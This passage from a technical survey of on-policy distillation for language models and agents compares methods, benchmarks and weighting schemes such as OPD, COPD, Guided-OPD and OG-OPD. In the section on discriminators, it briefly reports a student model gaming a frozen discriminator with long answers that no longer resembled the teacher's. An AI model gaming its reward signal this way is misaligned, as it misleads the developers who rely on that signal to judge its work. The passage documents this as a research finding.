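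In his own version of the experiment, Lu fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 400,000 examples, and it then solved 60% of the AIME problems. About 150 steps of OPD raised this to 70%. He estimated by extrapolation that further fine-tuning would need about 2 million examples to reach 70%. OPD took about one-ninth of the computation if those examples already existed, and one-thirtieth if the teacher first had to write them. These ratios depend on the extrapolation, and they don't compare OPD with reinforcement learning.

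Lu made that comparison directly in another experiment, training a model by reinforcement learning for 70 steps and then using the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy caught up with its teacher in fewer than ten steps and used 50 to 100 times less computation, not counting the computation used to train the teacher. Lu's explanation is that reinforcement learning spends most of its computation searching for a good strategy, which a student can then copy with little computation.

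Part of the saving comes from having the teacher grade tokens instead of writing them. To write 1,000 tokens, a language model has to run 1,000 times in sequence, because each token depends on the ones before it, but it can grade 1,000 existing tokens in parallel in a single pass. The number of arithmetic operations is similar, but graphics processors are much faster at parallel work. Lu estimates that the ninefold saving in operations is closer to eighteenfold in GPU time. The small student does all the slow writing, and the teacher can grade an attempt before it is finished.

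*DeepSeek-V4*, the 2026 report on a family of large open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes OPD on a much larger scale. DeepSeek had previously used a mixed stage of reinforcement learning to train its models on many kinds of task at once, and it replaced this whole stage with OPD. The company first trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and programming, using fine-tuning and GRPO. More than ten of these specialists then taught a single student, which learned from the relevant one on each task. DeepSeek still relies on reinforcement learning to produce the skills, but uses OPD to combine them in one model.

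DeepSeek also went back to comparing probabilities over the full vocabulary. A signal based only on the token the student chose is right on average but noisy, and DeepSeek reports that it often makes training unstable. In the example above, the signal from one choice could be −1.95, 0 or +1.39, while the full comparison would use all three actions every time. The full comparison takes a lot of computing resources with a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, so DeepSeek stores a compact internal result from each teacher and reconstructs the probabilities when it needs them. The developers of the open models MiMo and GLM-5 have also adopted OPD.

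### Results on agents

For an agent, OPD adds up the token signals over every turn, and the student's own actions determine the situations in which the teacher grades it. Results vary widely. *TurnOPD* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used teachers specialised in each environment, and with plain OPD a 1.7-billion-parameter student reached 83.0% on ALFWorld after 4.4 hours of training. *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a general 32-billion-parameter teacher that itself succeeded in only 52.1% of attempts, and OPD raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student from 19.4% to just 22.3%. The two experiments probably differ in other ways, but a large teacher evidently isn't enough if it is mediocre at the task.

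On software tasks, OPD was the strongest of the standard methods that Li and colleagues compared with their version of DAgger. After OPD, their 4-billion-parameter student solved 23.4% of SWE-bench Verified and their 8-billion-parameter student 26.2%, more than the same models solved after GRPO or fine-tuning on demonstrations. One known weakness of OPD is that the teacher's judgments become less reliable in later turns, as Li, Zheng and colleagues found in *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026).

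OPD also can't guide a student beyond its teacher's level, and in practice the student may stop well short of it. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), students learned to answer open-ended questions from a teacher that could read the written grading criteria. OPD beat fine-tuning on the teacher's answers (0.618 to 0.555 on a set of research questions), but students levelled off well below their teacher. They also scored lower on all three benchmarks than students trained with the criteria directly as a reward. The paper recommends using OPD to prepare for reinforcement learning, not to replace it.

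### Teachers that return only text

Ordinary OPD needs the teacher's probability for tokens that someone else wrote, which rules out black-box teachers such as GPT and Gemini.

Even an open teacher may not be suitable, because the two models must divide text into the same tokens. If the student writes "coffeemachine" as "coffee" and "machine", but the teacher splits it after "cof", the teacher has no equivalent probability for the student's first token. For this reason, researchers tend to choose both models from one family, and *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) pairs Llama 3.1 teachers with Llama 3.2 students. Methods for translating between vocabularies exist, but mismatched tokens can still register as disagreements when the models agree.

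Several groups have developed substitutes that need only the teacher's text, where the provider's terms allow its use. They differ in what the teacher must produce and how finely they assign credit.

**Discriminators.** Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, train a second model, the discriminator, to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. It learns from pairs of answers, with the teacher's always treated as the better one, using the same form of loss as iStar's scorer. The student trains with GRPO to raise the scores the discriminator gives its answers. The discriminator keeps training as the student improves, so that it learns to detect the remaining differences. When the researchers froze the discriminator instead, the student learned within about 300 steps to get high scores with answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer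 resembled the teacher's.

With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, a 14-billion-parameter student improved from 50.0 to 52.1 on a test of chat answers graded by GPT-4o. Simple fine-tuning on the teacher's answers reached 50.6, and the teacher scored 51.7. These differences are small, and the grades may partly reflect style. A later paper, *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), points out that the reward depends on which of the student's answers the discriminator trains on, and adds lasting comparisons to make the reward more stable.

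**Rubrics.** In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the teacher writes four answers to each problem and compares them with eight by the student. It turns the differences into a rubric of 4 to 12 weighted criteria, then checks each of the student's answers against the rubric without seeing who wrote the answer. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets.

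One problem asks when n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 is divisible by 2024. It never is, because the expression is always odd. One student factorised the expression correctly but missed the general argument, and another invented a derivation and guessed 337. Their rubric scores were 0.77 and 0.23. A judge that gave a single overall score separated them less, with scores of 0.70 and 0.55.

Hong and colleagues also compared this method with ordinary OPD, using the same open teacher for both. A 4-billion-parameter student averaged 15.6% on four mathematics competitions before training, 32.8% after OPD and 45.9% after training with rubrics. The teacher averaged 56.5%. The researchers think rubrics worked better, even though they require less access to the teacher, because the teacher's probabilities are a poor guide to correctness. Given a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the rubric scores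 the correct one higher 90% of the time, while the teacher assigns it the higher probability only 35% of the time.

The OPD signal is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, and that measurement tests only half of it. Rubrics may also have a special advantage in mathematics. A teacher that has solved the problem four times often has the correct answer, so its criteria can work much like an outcome reward. For an agent, a rubric score for the whole attempt would bring back the original problem of all turns sharing a single reward.

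**Continuations.** Wang and colleagues' method, OLIVE, lets the student act for five or ten turns and then hands control to the teacher for up to five more. The student trains on the teacher's turns by supervised fine-tuning, with its own turns as context. In effect, this minimises forward KL in situations the student reached. It also shows the student what to do after a correction. Under OPD, the teacher may give a low probability to taking the cup, but the attempt still continues with the student holding it.

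| Environment | Student before training | OPD | OLIVE | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 19.4% | 22.3% | 40.0% | 52.1% |
| ScienceWorld | 0.1% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 15.6% |
| TextCraft | 23.0% | 29.5% | 55.3% | 85.5% |
| BabyAI | 38.3% | 43.1% | 67.5% | 83.3% |
| SearchQA | 30.5% | 29.6% | 39.1% | 55.1% |

The teacher here was an open model so that OLIVE could be compared with OPD. Wang and colleagues also used GPT-5.4-mini, which returned only text, as a teacher on ScienceWorld. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of its demonstrations did better than OLIVE for the first two passes through the training tasks but then stopped improving. OLIVE kept improving and finished 13 percentage points ahead after five passes.

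Li and colleagues' version of DAgger also relies on the teacher's text. At each turn of an attempt, either the student or the teacher acts, chosen at random, and the teacher writes the response it would give even when the student acts. This method beat OPD by 3.9 points with the smaller student and 3.6 with the larger. But generating text is much slower for the teacher than grading it.

*OmniOPD* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the teacher less, consulting it only at the points where the student was most uncertain. The teacher writes several short continuations from each point, and the student's own passage gets more credit the more words it shares with them. The paper reports relative gains of up to 28.6% over ordinary OPD in mathematics. Shared words are a crude measure for agents, though, since "take the cup" and "take the mug" differ by only one word but can be different actions.

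**Agreement on actions.** Yuan, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *ActionOPD*, compare what the two models decide to do and ignore how they phrase their reasoning. At every turn, the student writes four responses and the teacher writes three. A program checks whether the tool calls match, and a language model settles the unclear cases. With c matches among the teacher's three responses, the reward is

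- −1 if the action is invalid
- 0 if it is valid but c = 0
- 1 + 0.5 · (c − 1)/2 if c is at least 1

Suppose the teacher goes to the other countertop in two of its responses and opens a cupboard in the third. The student earns 1.25 for going to the countertop, 1 for opening the cupboard and 0 for taking the cup. The environment then carries out the response with the highest reward, and all four student responses contribute to the update. As with reverse KL, the student can earn high rewards by concentrating on the teacher's most common action. It also has to propose a good action sometimes, because it learns nothing from four responses with equal rewards.

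Yuan and colleagues tested the students on four agent benchmarks left out of training. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the teacher, a 4-billion-parameter student's average rose from 30.8 to 37.7 and an 8-billion-parameter student's from 35.6 to 40.0. The teacher averaged 71.2. In a separate comparison on customer-service tasks, matching whole decisions (ActionOPD) worked about as well as matching tokens (ordinary OPD). ActionOPD's success rate on single attempts was 0.4 points higher, but OPD succeeded four times in a row more often.

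### A student that asks for advice

In all these methods, the training program decides when to consult the teacher. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Communicative On-Policy Distillation*, leave this to the student. Their method, COPD, appeared in November 2026 and works as follows:

1. The student attempts tasks, sometimes with access to an adviser and sometimes without. When it has access, it can send the adviser a question in its own words at any turn. The adviser replies in text but never acts.
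2. The program stores every attempt in which the student asked for advice and succeeded. The record includes the questions, replies, actions and results.
3. The student attempts the same task again from the beginning, without the adviser.
4. The current student grades each token of this new attempt twice. The first time, it sees only the new attempt up to that point. The second time, it also sees the stored success.
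5. The difference between the two log-probabilities becomes the signal for that token, within fixed limits.

The signal has the same form as in ordinary OPD:

log π_student(token | new attempt, stored success) − log π_student(token | new attempt)

The grader is the student itself with extra information, so this is a form of self-distillation, and the adviser's probabilities and vocabulary don't matter. In one example, a student building a shop's website asked how to arrange the product cards, and the adviser recommended a uniform grid with square pictures. When the student later builds the same page alone, its better-informed version should give a higher probability to code that sets up such a grid. The student is also trained with PPO on the task's rewards throughout, which teaches it to do the tasks and to ask useful questions.

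Luo and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the adviser and trained students on 6,400 attempts. They then tested the students without advice on 640 tasks from five areas: shopping, coding, automated research, general tasks and visual design. They ran the black-box methods described above on the same 4-billion-parameter student.

| Training | Average score without advice |
|---|---|
| none | 45.3 |
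| OLIVE | 47.2 |
| discriminator, after initial fine-tuning | 48.9 |
| OmniOPD | 49.1 |
| rubrics | 49.6 |
| ActionOPD | 51.2 |
| reinforcement learning on task rewards alone | 54.2 |
| COPD | 59.8 |
| (teacher) | 80.7 |

The fairest measure of what the teacher's advice adds to COPD is its 5.6-point lead over reinforcement learning from task rewards alone. With 640 test tasks, that lead is roughly two standard errors, so the advantage is probably real but its size is uncertain. COPD's gain of 14.5 points is about two and a half times that of ActionOPD, the best of five rival methods. But COPD also learns from task rewards, while the rivals, as Luo and colleagues describe them, learn only from the teacher, and all five did worse than reinforcement learning without a teacher.

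The student still scored far below its adviser. The gap was largest in coding, where the student scored 36.7 and the adviser 78.1, but in visual design the student nearly matched the adviser, with 48.2 to 50.4. A 9-billion-parameter student gained less from the same training, rising from 54.2 to 61.3.

The most informative experiment tested each student both with and without the adviser:

| 4-billion-parameter student | With adviser | Without adviser |
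|---|---|---|
| before training | 55.1 | 45.3 |
| after training with advice and task rewards, but no distillation | 62.4 | 47.5 |
| after COPD | 61.4 | 59.8 |

Without the distillation step, the student learned to use advice very well but hardly improved at working without it. Alone, it even did worse than a student trained only on task rewards, with no adviser. Distillation closed nearly all of that gap. Fine-tuning the student directly on its earlier successful advised attempts worked less well than grading fresh attempts, reaching 55.4 without the adviser.

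The advice itself also mattered. The student scored only 52.1 when it distilled from its own unaided successes instead. Deleting the adviser's replies from the stored attempts lowered the score from 59.8 to 56.9, and replacing them with replies about a different task lowered it to 54.6. About half of COPD's lead over task rewards alone depends on the adviser's replies. The rest may come from the actions in the stored attempts, which the advice had already improved.

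By the end of training, the student asked for help less often. It asked at least one question in 48.9% of attempts at the start, 55.2% after 20 updates and 38.9% after 100. Its questions also became clearer and more relevant, with GPT-6 Astra's grades for them rising from 51.2 to 85.8 out of 100.

Both students also improved on other benchmarks, again without advice. The smaller student improved from 23.1% to 28.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, and from 11.2% to 16.5% on the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro V2. The larger one improved from 23.1% to 33.0% on Terminal-Bench and from 23.1% to 27.5% on SWE-Bench Pro. COPD needs tasks with an automatic check for success, and the student can distil only from tasks it has solved with advice. Luo and colleagues tested only one adviser and no student larger than 9 billion parameters.

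## When the teacher's guidance does not help the student

On-policy distillation assumes that a student improves by moving closer to a better teacher. This can fail when the student's mistakes lead to situations where the teacher is a poor guide. It can also fail when the student can't carry out the rest of the teacher's plan, because a step that works for the teacher may then not work for the student.

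### How small errors grow

A student that trains only on demonstrations is prone to distribution shift. For example, a good teacher never ends up at the coffee machine with a hot cup when the task asks for a mug, so its demonstrations don't show how to recover from that mistake. A student that makes the mistake hasn't been shown what to do next, so it is more likely to make another, which takes it even further from the situations it trained on.

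Suppose the student errs on 1% of turns in familiar situations and, in the worst case, gets every turn wrong after its first error. On a 50-turn task, it will take about 11 wrong turns on average. For an error rate ε and T turns, the general worst-case bound is

wrong turns ≤ ε · T² = 0.01 · 50² = 25

If the student instead errs on 1% of turns in the situations it actually reaches, the bound is much lower:

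wrong turns ≤ ε · T = 0.01 · 50 = 0.5

A student's error can grow with the square of the task's length when training covers only the situations the teacher encounters, but only in proportion to the length when training covers the situations the student encounters. Li and colleagues, in their paper on DAgger for language-model agents, use this difference to explain why demonstrations alone are a weak basis for learning long tasks.

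DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") is the classic way to get from the first case to the second. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). It repeats four steps:

1. The student attempts the task, with the teacher choosing some of the actions in early rounds.
2. For every situation that comes up, the teacher gives the action it would take there.
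3. The program adds these answers to the ones from all earlier rounds.
4. The student trains on the whole collection.

In the original experiments, DAgger did better than earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game, with a human teacher, and at playing Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the teacher.

The linear bound limits the number of wrong turns, but an agent that makes few of them can still fail many tasks. If errors occur independently on 1% of turns, about 40% of 50-turn attempts contain at least one error, and one is enough to fail the task if the agent can't undo it. The student must also be able to match the teacher in all the situations it reaches, which a small model may not be able to do.

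Most importantly, the bound assumes the teacher's action is correct in every situation. That is reasonable for a planning program, which can compute a good move from any position in the game. But a language model may not have a good answer after ten turns of another model's mistakes. On-policy distillation (OPD), like DAgger, already trains the student in the situations it reaches itself, so its weak point on long tasks is the quality of the teacher's guidance in those situations.

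### Keeping the student on familiar ground

The developers of Guided-OPD, Li and colleagues, tested how well a teacher copes with a student's attempts by measuring its *perplexity* on the student's text:

perplexity = exp(average of −log π_teacher over the student's tokens)

A perplexity of 2 means that the teacher typically gave the student's tokens a probability of one half. Under ordinary OPD, perplexity rose from turn to turn, and it was only slightly lower after 200 training steps than after 100. The researchers conclude that the student's errors lead it into situations unfamiliar to the teacher, so the teacher becomes uncertain and its grades unreliable.

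The measurement doesn't quite establish this conclusion, because a teacher can also give the student's action a low probability when the teacher strongly favors another one. Its grade would then be useful. But the conclusion fits the mathematics experiments described earlier, in which a teacher became less successful at completing a student's partial solutions as those grew longer.

Guided-OPD addresses this problem by letting the teacher take some of the turns. Each turn goes to the teacher with probability β and to the student otherwise. β falls smoothly from 1 to 0 over the first 80% of training, and the last 20% is ordinary OPD. The student learns from its own turns by reverse KL, as usual, and from the teacher's turns by forward KL, because those are demonstrations. Swapping the two directions gave much worse results.

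The teacher was a general model with 30 billion parameters. Averaged over ALFWorld (familiar and unfamiliar rooms), ScienceWorld and WebShop, it succeeded 27.7% of the time, and its students did as follows:

| Student's parameters | Before training | OPD | Guided-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.6% | 11.3% | 15.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 6.6% | 16.1% | 19.9% |
| 4 billion | 17.1% | 21.1% | 25.4% |

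The paper reports an average relative gain of 25.5% in success rate, or about four percentage points. The relative gain was largest for the smallest student, which supports the researchers' account because weaker students make more mistakes and so drift further.

*Teacher–Student Gaps Are Not Enough* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later compared both methods in five combinations of models and environments and found a smaller advantage for Guided-OPD. It was ahead in all five, but by only 0.6 to 6.3 points, with an average relative gain of about 11%. The largest lead, on WebShop, came with a standard deviation of 9.6 points between training runs.

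### An answer from the teacher at every turn

The version of DAgger for language-model agents described earlier also mixes the two models' turns and gradually reduces the teacher's share. It trains the student only on responses the teacher writes, whereas Guided-OPD grades the student's own turns.

The DAgger researchers also tested a variant in which the student acts alone at first and the teacher then finishes the attempt. The table gives the share of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, excluding the 34 of the 500 problems that wouldn't run in their set-up.

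| Training | 4-billion-parameter student | 8-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| none | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| fine-tuning on successful demonstrations | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| OPD | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger leads OPD by 18 problems for the smaller student and 17 for the larger. Neither lead would be conclusive alone, but the two results agree.

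Li and colleagues also measured distribution shift directly. They let students attempt 100 tasks alone and computed the reverse KL between student and teacher in the situations that came up. For a student fine-tuned on demonstrations, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 even though the student was still getting better at imitating the demonstrations. With DAgger, the divergence fell to about 0.10 and stayed there.

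OPD's disadvantage was mainly at the start. After about 3,000 training samples, its divergence was still around 0.126, and the OPD student solved 13% of a fixed set of 100 problems, compared with 20% for the DAgger student. A weak student's early attempts soon go wrong, so under OPD much of the teacher's feedback covers situations from which the student can't recover. When the teacher takes some of the turns, more of the early attempts make progress.

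The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 assign a main cause to each remaining failed attempt. Before training, the smaller student submitted a solution in only 52.1% of attempts. This share rose to about 98% with fine-tuning, OPD or DAgger, and hardly changed with GRPO. DAgger's advantage over OPD therefore comes from better solutions rather than more submissions. The student submitted solutions with syntax or runtime errors on about 15% of all problems after fine-tuning, 13% after OPD and 11% after DAgger.

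The paper also reports that among attempts without a submission, 44.3% of the OPD student's and 22.7% of the DAgger student's got stuck in repetitive loops. These percentages describe only about seven and ten attempts, so they are weak evidence about either method. The most common failure for both students was submitting a wrong solution, which accounted for about 64% of the DAgger student's unsuccessful submissions and 63% of the OPD student's.

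### When a small gap is misleading

Zhou and colleagues, who developed TurnOPD, found that students and teachers disagreed most in the early turns of an attempt, rather than in the last turns, as one would expect if they drifted apart. On ALFWorld, the first three turns accounted for nearly half of the total KL loss, while the last third of the turns they could measure reliably accounted for only about 4%. The teacher's uncertainty, measured as the entropy of its predictions, often fell in later turns. It rose in some later turns of a search task, but the gap between the models was still largest at the start.

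These findings can be reconciled with Guided-OPD's, because perplexity has two components:

log(perplexity) ≈ reverse KL + the student's own entropy

Perplexity can rise while the gap shrinks if the student becomes less sure of its actions. *ATOD* (Tan, Zong and colleagues, 2026) reports both parts of this pattern in a 1.7-billion-parameter student trained on ALFWorld with ordinary OPD, where the gap was larger in early turns and the student stayed uncertain in later ones. Some of the rise in perplexity that Guided-OPD attributes to the teacher may therefore come from the student. Guided-OPD's teacher was also much weaker than TurnOPD's. It solved about 42% of ALFWorld tasks, while TurnOPD's had trained on the environment and solved 91%.

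A small gap late in an attempt doesn't mean the student has learned what to do there. On ALFWorld, the gap was usually smaller in attempts that failed than in those that succeeded. The TurnOPD researchers attribute this to repetition. If an agent has written "look" five times in a row, both models expect a sixth, whatever they would do with a clean history. When such patterns determine a share λ of the next token's probability, the measured gap obeys

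measured KL ≤ (1 − λ) · KL between the models' remaining preferences

With λ = 0.9, the grades reveal at most a tenth of the real disagreement.

*Know When to Stop, Where to Restart* (2026) qualifies both accounts with a measurement on customer-service tasks. The teacher's approval of the student's text dropped at the student's first wrong action, regardless of the number of turns or the length of the attempt. The teacher also did not steadily adapt to the student's writing over many turns. The models' chat format deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so much of that writing never reaches the teacher. How severely an agent drifts may therefore depend on such formatting choices as well as on the task. The turn number is also a crude guide to the teacher's reliability, since one student may go wrong in turn 2 and another in turn 20.

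TurnOPD uses the turn number, partly to save time. It stops attempts early when the later turns provide little signal, but lets them run long enough to include at least 80% of the successful ones. During training, it also gradually shifts weight away from the early turns, which contain most of the tokens, until every turn counts equally. For a 1.7-billion-parameter student on ALFWorld, together these changes raised the success rate from 83.0% to 86.3% and cut training time from 4.4 hours to 1.9. Stopping early saved the time but did not improve the success rate (82.8%), while equalising the turns alone raised it to 85.1%. In a multi-hop search task, TurnOPD was faster than OPD but slightly less accurate after the same number of training steps.

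### Good advice that the student can't use

A teacher's advice can lower the student's chance of success even when the teacher knows exactly what to do. For example, a household agent may follow an expert's advice to try the cupboards but not open them.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took situations from the attempts of a 1.7-billion-parameter student and asked a 32-billion-parameter teacher for an action that differed from the student's. They then continued from each situation five times with the student's action and five times with the teacher's, and the unchanged student took all the remaining turns. They counted an action as good if at least three of its five runs succeeded, and as bad if at most one did. The teacher *rescued* a decision if its action was good and the student's was bad, and *harmed* it in the reverse case.

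The table covers the fifth of situations where the two models' token probabilities differed most.

| Result | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| teacher's action rescued the attempt | 9 of 172 (5.2%) | 9 of 73 (12.3%) |
| teacher's action harmed the attempt | 4 of 172 (2.3%) | 14 of 73 (19.2%) |
| both actions were good | 2 of 172 (1.2%) | 7 of 73 (9.6%) |
| after the teacher's action, the teacher could finish but the student couldn't | 26 of 172 (15.1%) | 19 of 73 (26.0%) |

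There were 18 rescues and 18 harms among the 245 decisions in the two environments. The paper's headline rates, 8.8% for rescue and 10.8% for harm, make harm look more common because they are averages of the two environments' rates. Rescue was more common than harm in one environment and less common in the other.

Some of these cases must be due to chance. If both actions had a 40% chance of success, five independent trials of each would produce an apparent rescue about 11% of the time and an apparent harm just as often. The last row is better evidence for the paper's explanation. In roughly a fifth of decisions, the teacher's action led to a situation that was useful only to the teacher. In most of the situations with the greatest disagreement between the models, changing this one action made no clear difference to the student's result.

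The same test then became part of a training method, outcome-guided on-policy distillation (OG-OPD). For each attempt, it works as follows:

1. The teacher grades every token, as in ordinary OPD.
2. The program scales each turn's grades so that turns with large gaps don't dominate. A turn whose gap is twice that of the first turn gets half the weight.
3. It looks for a turn where the gap is large and has suddenly grown, and where the teacher would take a different action.
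4. It restores the environment to that turn and runs the student once from its own action and once from the teacher's.
5. If the student fails after its own action and succeeds after the teacher's, the weight of that turn rises to 1.5. Otherwise it stays the same.

The student never trains on the teacher's action. The extra weight only makes the grades on the student's original response count for more. OG-OPD doesn't reduce the weight when the teacher's action does harm. That may be sensible, because an action the student can't follow up yet could be the right one after more training.

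With the 32-billion-parameter teacher, the 1.7-billion-parameter student's success rate, averaged over three training runs, rose from 28.0% with ordinary OPD to 45.7% on WebShop, from 13.0% to 16.6% on ScienceWorld and from 20.1% to 24.2% on ALFWorld. The best competing method reached 38.7% on WebShop and 24.1% on ALFWorld, so the lead on ALFWorld was only 0.1 percentage points. Each training step took 1.42 to 1.48 times as long as with ordinary OPD.

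The paired test helped much more on WebShop than on ScienceWorld. When the program raised the weight of a suspicious turn without running the test, the student reached 35.0% on WebShop, compared with 45.7% with the test, and 14.9% on ScienceWorld, compared with 16.6%. This may be because the teacher's advice did harm more often on WebShop. With neither the test nor the extra weight, the ScienceWorld student reached only 3.8%, much worse than with ordinary OPD. Turning down the grades wherever the models disagree evidently discards some of the corrections the student needs most.

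### Deciding when to trust the teacher

*Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026) divides the remedies into two groups. Some, such as Guided-OPD, change the situations in which the student practises. Others keep the student's attempts as they are and change how much each turn's grades count. *UOPD* (2026) combines both approaches, using the teacher's uncertainty to decide whether the student or the teacher acts and how much weight the grades get.

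Methods that change the weights need some sign that the guidance is worth following. Two more methods are SAGE-OPD, from *SAGE-OPD* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), and Δ-OPD, from *Progress-Aware On-Policy Distillation for Multimodal Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | What decides how the teacher's grades count | What it needs besides the grades |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE-OPD | the teacher's verdict on the turn and its confidence | one more query to the teacher per turn |
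| ATOD | disagreement between the models, or the student's uncertainty | a reward for the final outcome |
| TurnOPD | the turn's position and the stage of training | occasional full-length attempts |
| Δ-OPD | whether the turn changed the student's readiness to answer | the correct answer |
| OG-OPD | whether the student succeeds after the teacher's action | an environment that can return to an earlier state |

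In SAGE-OPD, the teacher reads each turn and its result and chooses no intervention, weak intervention or strong intervention, which count as 0, 0.5 and 1. A turn with a malformed or failed command gets 1 automatically. SAGE-OPD then multiplies this number by the teacher's confidence, which is the average probability of its most likely token at each position. If the teacher chooses strong intervention with a confidence of 0.6, the turn counts for 0.6.

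This avoids penalising the student for a harmless difference, such as searching the countertops in another order. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, a 1.7-billion-parameter student solved 70.1% of unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks under SAGE-OPD, compared with 61.9% under ordinary OPD and 64.9% under OPD with the same number of teacher queries. But with a 32-billion-parameter teacher, the same student solved 73.9% under SAGE-OPD and 74.9% under ordinary OPD. It solved 79.1% when SAGE-OPD used only the verdicts, without the confidence factor.

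TurnOPD's findings suggest why a teacher's confidence can mislead. When an agent repeats itself, the next token is easy to predict, so the teacher appears most confident where its grades are least informative. The verdict should catch many of these cases, because a teacher that reads the whole turn can recognise a pointless repetition even when it assigns the repeated tokens high probability.

**Disagreement and uncertainty.** ATOD scales the gap between the models (d) and the student's uncertainty (h) to run from 0 to 1 within each attempt, then combines them:

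weight = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − h)

A turn with d = 0.9 and h = 0.1 gets a weight of 0.91, and a turn with both at 0.1 gets 0.19. Including h keeps the weight from falling too low on late turns where the gap is small but the student is still uncertain about what to do.

ATOD thus gives large gaps more weight, while OG-OPD gives them less unless the paired test supports the teacher. Tan and colleagues' own experiments partly support OG-OPD's caution. Across six combinations of students and environments, weighting turns by disagreement alone averaged 77.2%, which was worse than the 80.7% from weighting all turns equally. Weighting by uncertainty alone averaged 81.5%, and the full method averaged 83.9%. The teachers had been trained on the tasks by reinforcement learning, and the researchers acknowledge that the benefit is harder to guarantee when a teacher is unreliable on the turns being weighted.

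**Progress towards the answer.** Δ-OPD trains agents that answer questions by searching and examining images, video and sound. Yang and colleagues found that a student can agree with its teacher turn by turn yet behave quite differently overall. The teacher made an average of 7.9 tool calls per question, and a student fine-tuned on its demonstrations made 7.8. After OPD, the student made 17.1. It exceeded 40 calls in 15.3% of attempts, and only 17% of the web searches in those attempts were distinct. One more search is nearly always a reasonable next step, so the teacher does not strongly penalize it at any single turn.

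To detect this, Δ-OPD computes the student's readiness after every turn:

readiness = average log-probability the student gives to the tokens of the correct answer, if it must answer now

A turn has made little progress if readiness changes by no more than 0.05, roughly a 5% change in the typical token's probability, or if the turn repeats an earlier tool call. A fall in readiness also counts as progress, because evidence against a wrong guess is useful even if it leaves the student temporarily less sure of the right one. People judged that 80 of 100 turns with almost no change in readiness had stalled.

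Turns that make progress use reverse KL, as in ordinary OPD. Stalled turns use forward KL, which pushes the student harder towards actions that the teacher favours and the student rarely considers. If the student was more ready to answer before a stalled turn than when it later answered correctly, the turn gets no training signal, so that training doesn't encourage the student to keep searching.

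On OmniGAIA, a set of 358 such questions, a 4-billion-parameter student's accuracy rose from 40.8% with OPD to 45.4%. The share of attempts that ran out of turns fell from 15.3% to 9.8%. Using forward KL equally often but on random turns gave 42.3% accuracy, so most of the gain depends on choosing the right turns. A 2-billion-parameter student also improved on OmniGAIA but did slightly worse than with OPD on a test of video research.

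These rules can't be ranked from the published results, because each paper reports its own method as the best overall and a method's gains often shrink when another group tests it. TurnOPD beat ordinary OPD by 2.3 points on OmniGAIA in Yang and colleagues' tests, but across their three benchmarks it was 0.2 points ahead with the larger student and 0.9 behind with the smaller. TCOD, which gradually lengthens the student's attempts, beat OPD in most of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons but had a lower average than OPD for two of the three students in the ATOD experiments.

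OG-OPD's criterion is the closest to what developers want because it checks whether the student succeeds. However, it takes a lot of computation and is noisy. If two actions each have a 40% chance of success, a single trial of each will make the teacher's action look better 24% of the time. The signs that take less computation are available at every turn, but they measure something else, such as the teacher's confidence or a change in the student's predictions.

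### Should guidance fade?

A student eventually has to work without its teacher, but experimental results on withdrawing the guidance during training appear to conflict. When Wei and colleagues gradually reduced the weight of the corrections in GTR, their card-playing agent stopped improving and its reasoning again showed signs of collapse. Guided-OPD and ATOD, however, both work better when the guidance fades.

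The difference is in what the agent has left to learn from after the guidance fades. In GTR, the corrections were the only direct supervision of the agent's reasoning. As their weight fell, the agent depended increasingly on the game's reward, which had caused the original collapse. Even with full guidance, the agent lost most of its games, so it had few successes to learn from.

Guided-OPD gradually reduces the number of turns the teacher takes, but the teacher still grades every token the student writes until training ends. The student increasingly has to deal with the consequences of its own actions, as it will in use. For a 1.7-billion-parameter student, keeping the teacher's share of turns constant at 25%, 50% or 75% gave average success rates of 16.1%, 15.6% and 14.8%, no better than the 16.1% of ordinary OPD. Gradually reducing the share to zero gave 19.9%. With constant shares, scores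 that award partial credit rose as the teacher took more turns, even though full successes became rarer. Li and colleagues conclude that a student with constant help learns to imitate intermediate steps but not to recover on its own.

How quickly the teacher's help is withdrawn also matters. In the best version, the teacher's share of turns fell slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again near zero. A steady decline gave 17.0%, and an exponential one, which removes most of the help early, gave 15.8%, slightly worse than ordinary OPD. If the help ends too soon, the student again makes early mistakes that spoil the rest of the attempt.

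ATOD does reduce the weight of the teacher's grades, but it raises the weight of the outcome reward at the same time:

A = κ · (turn weight) · (log π_teacher − log π_student) + ρ · A_GRPO

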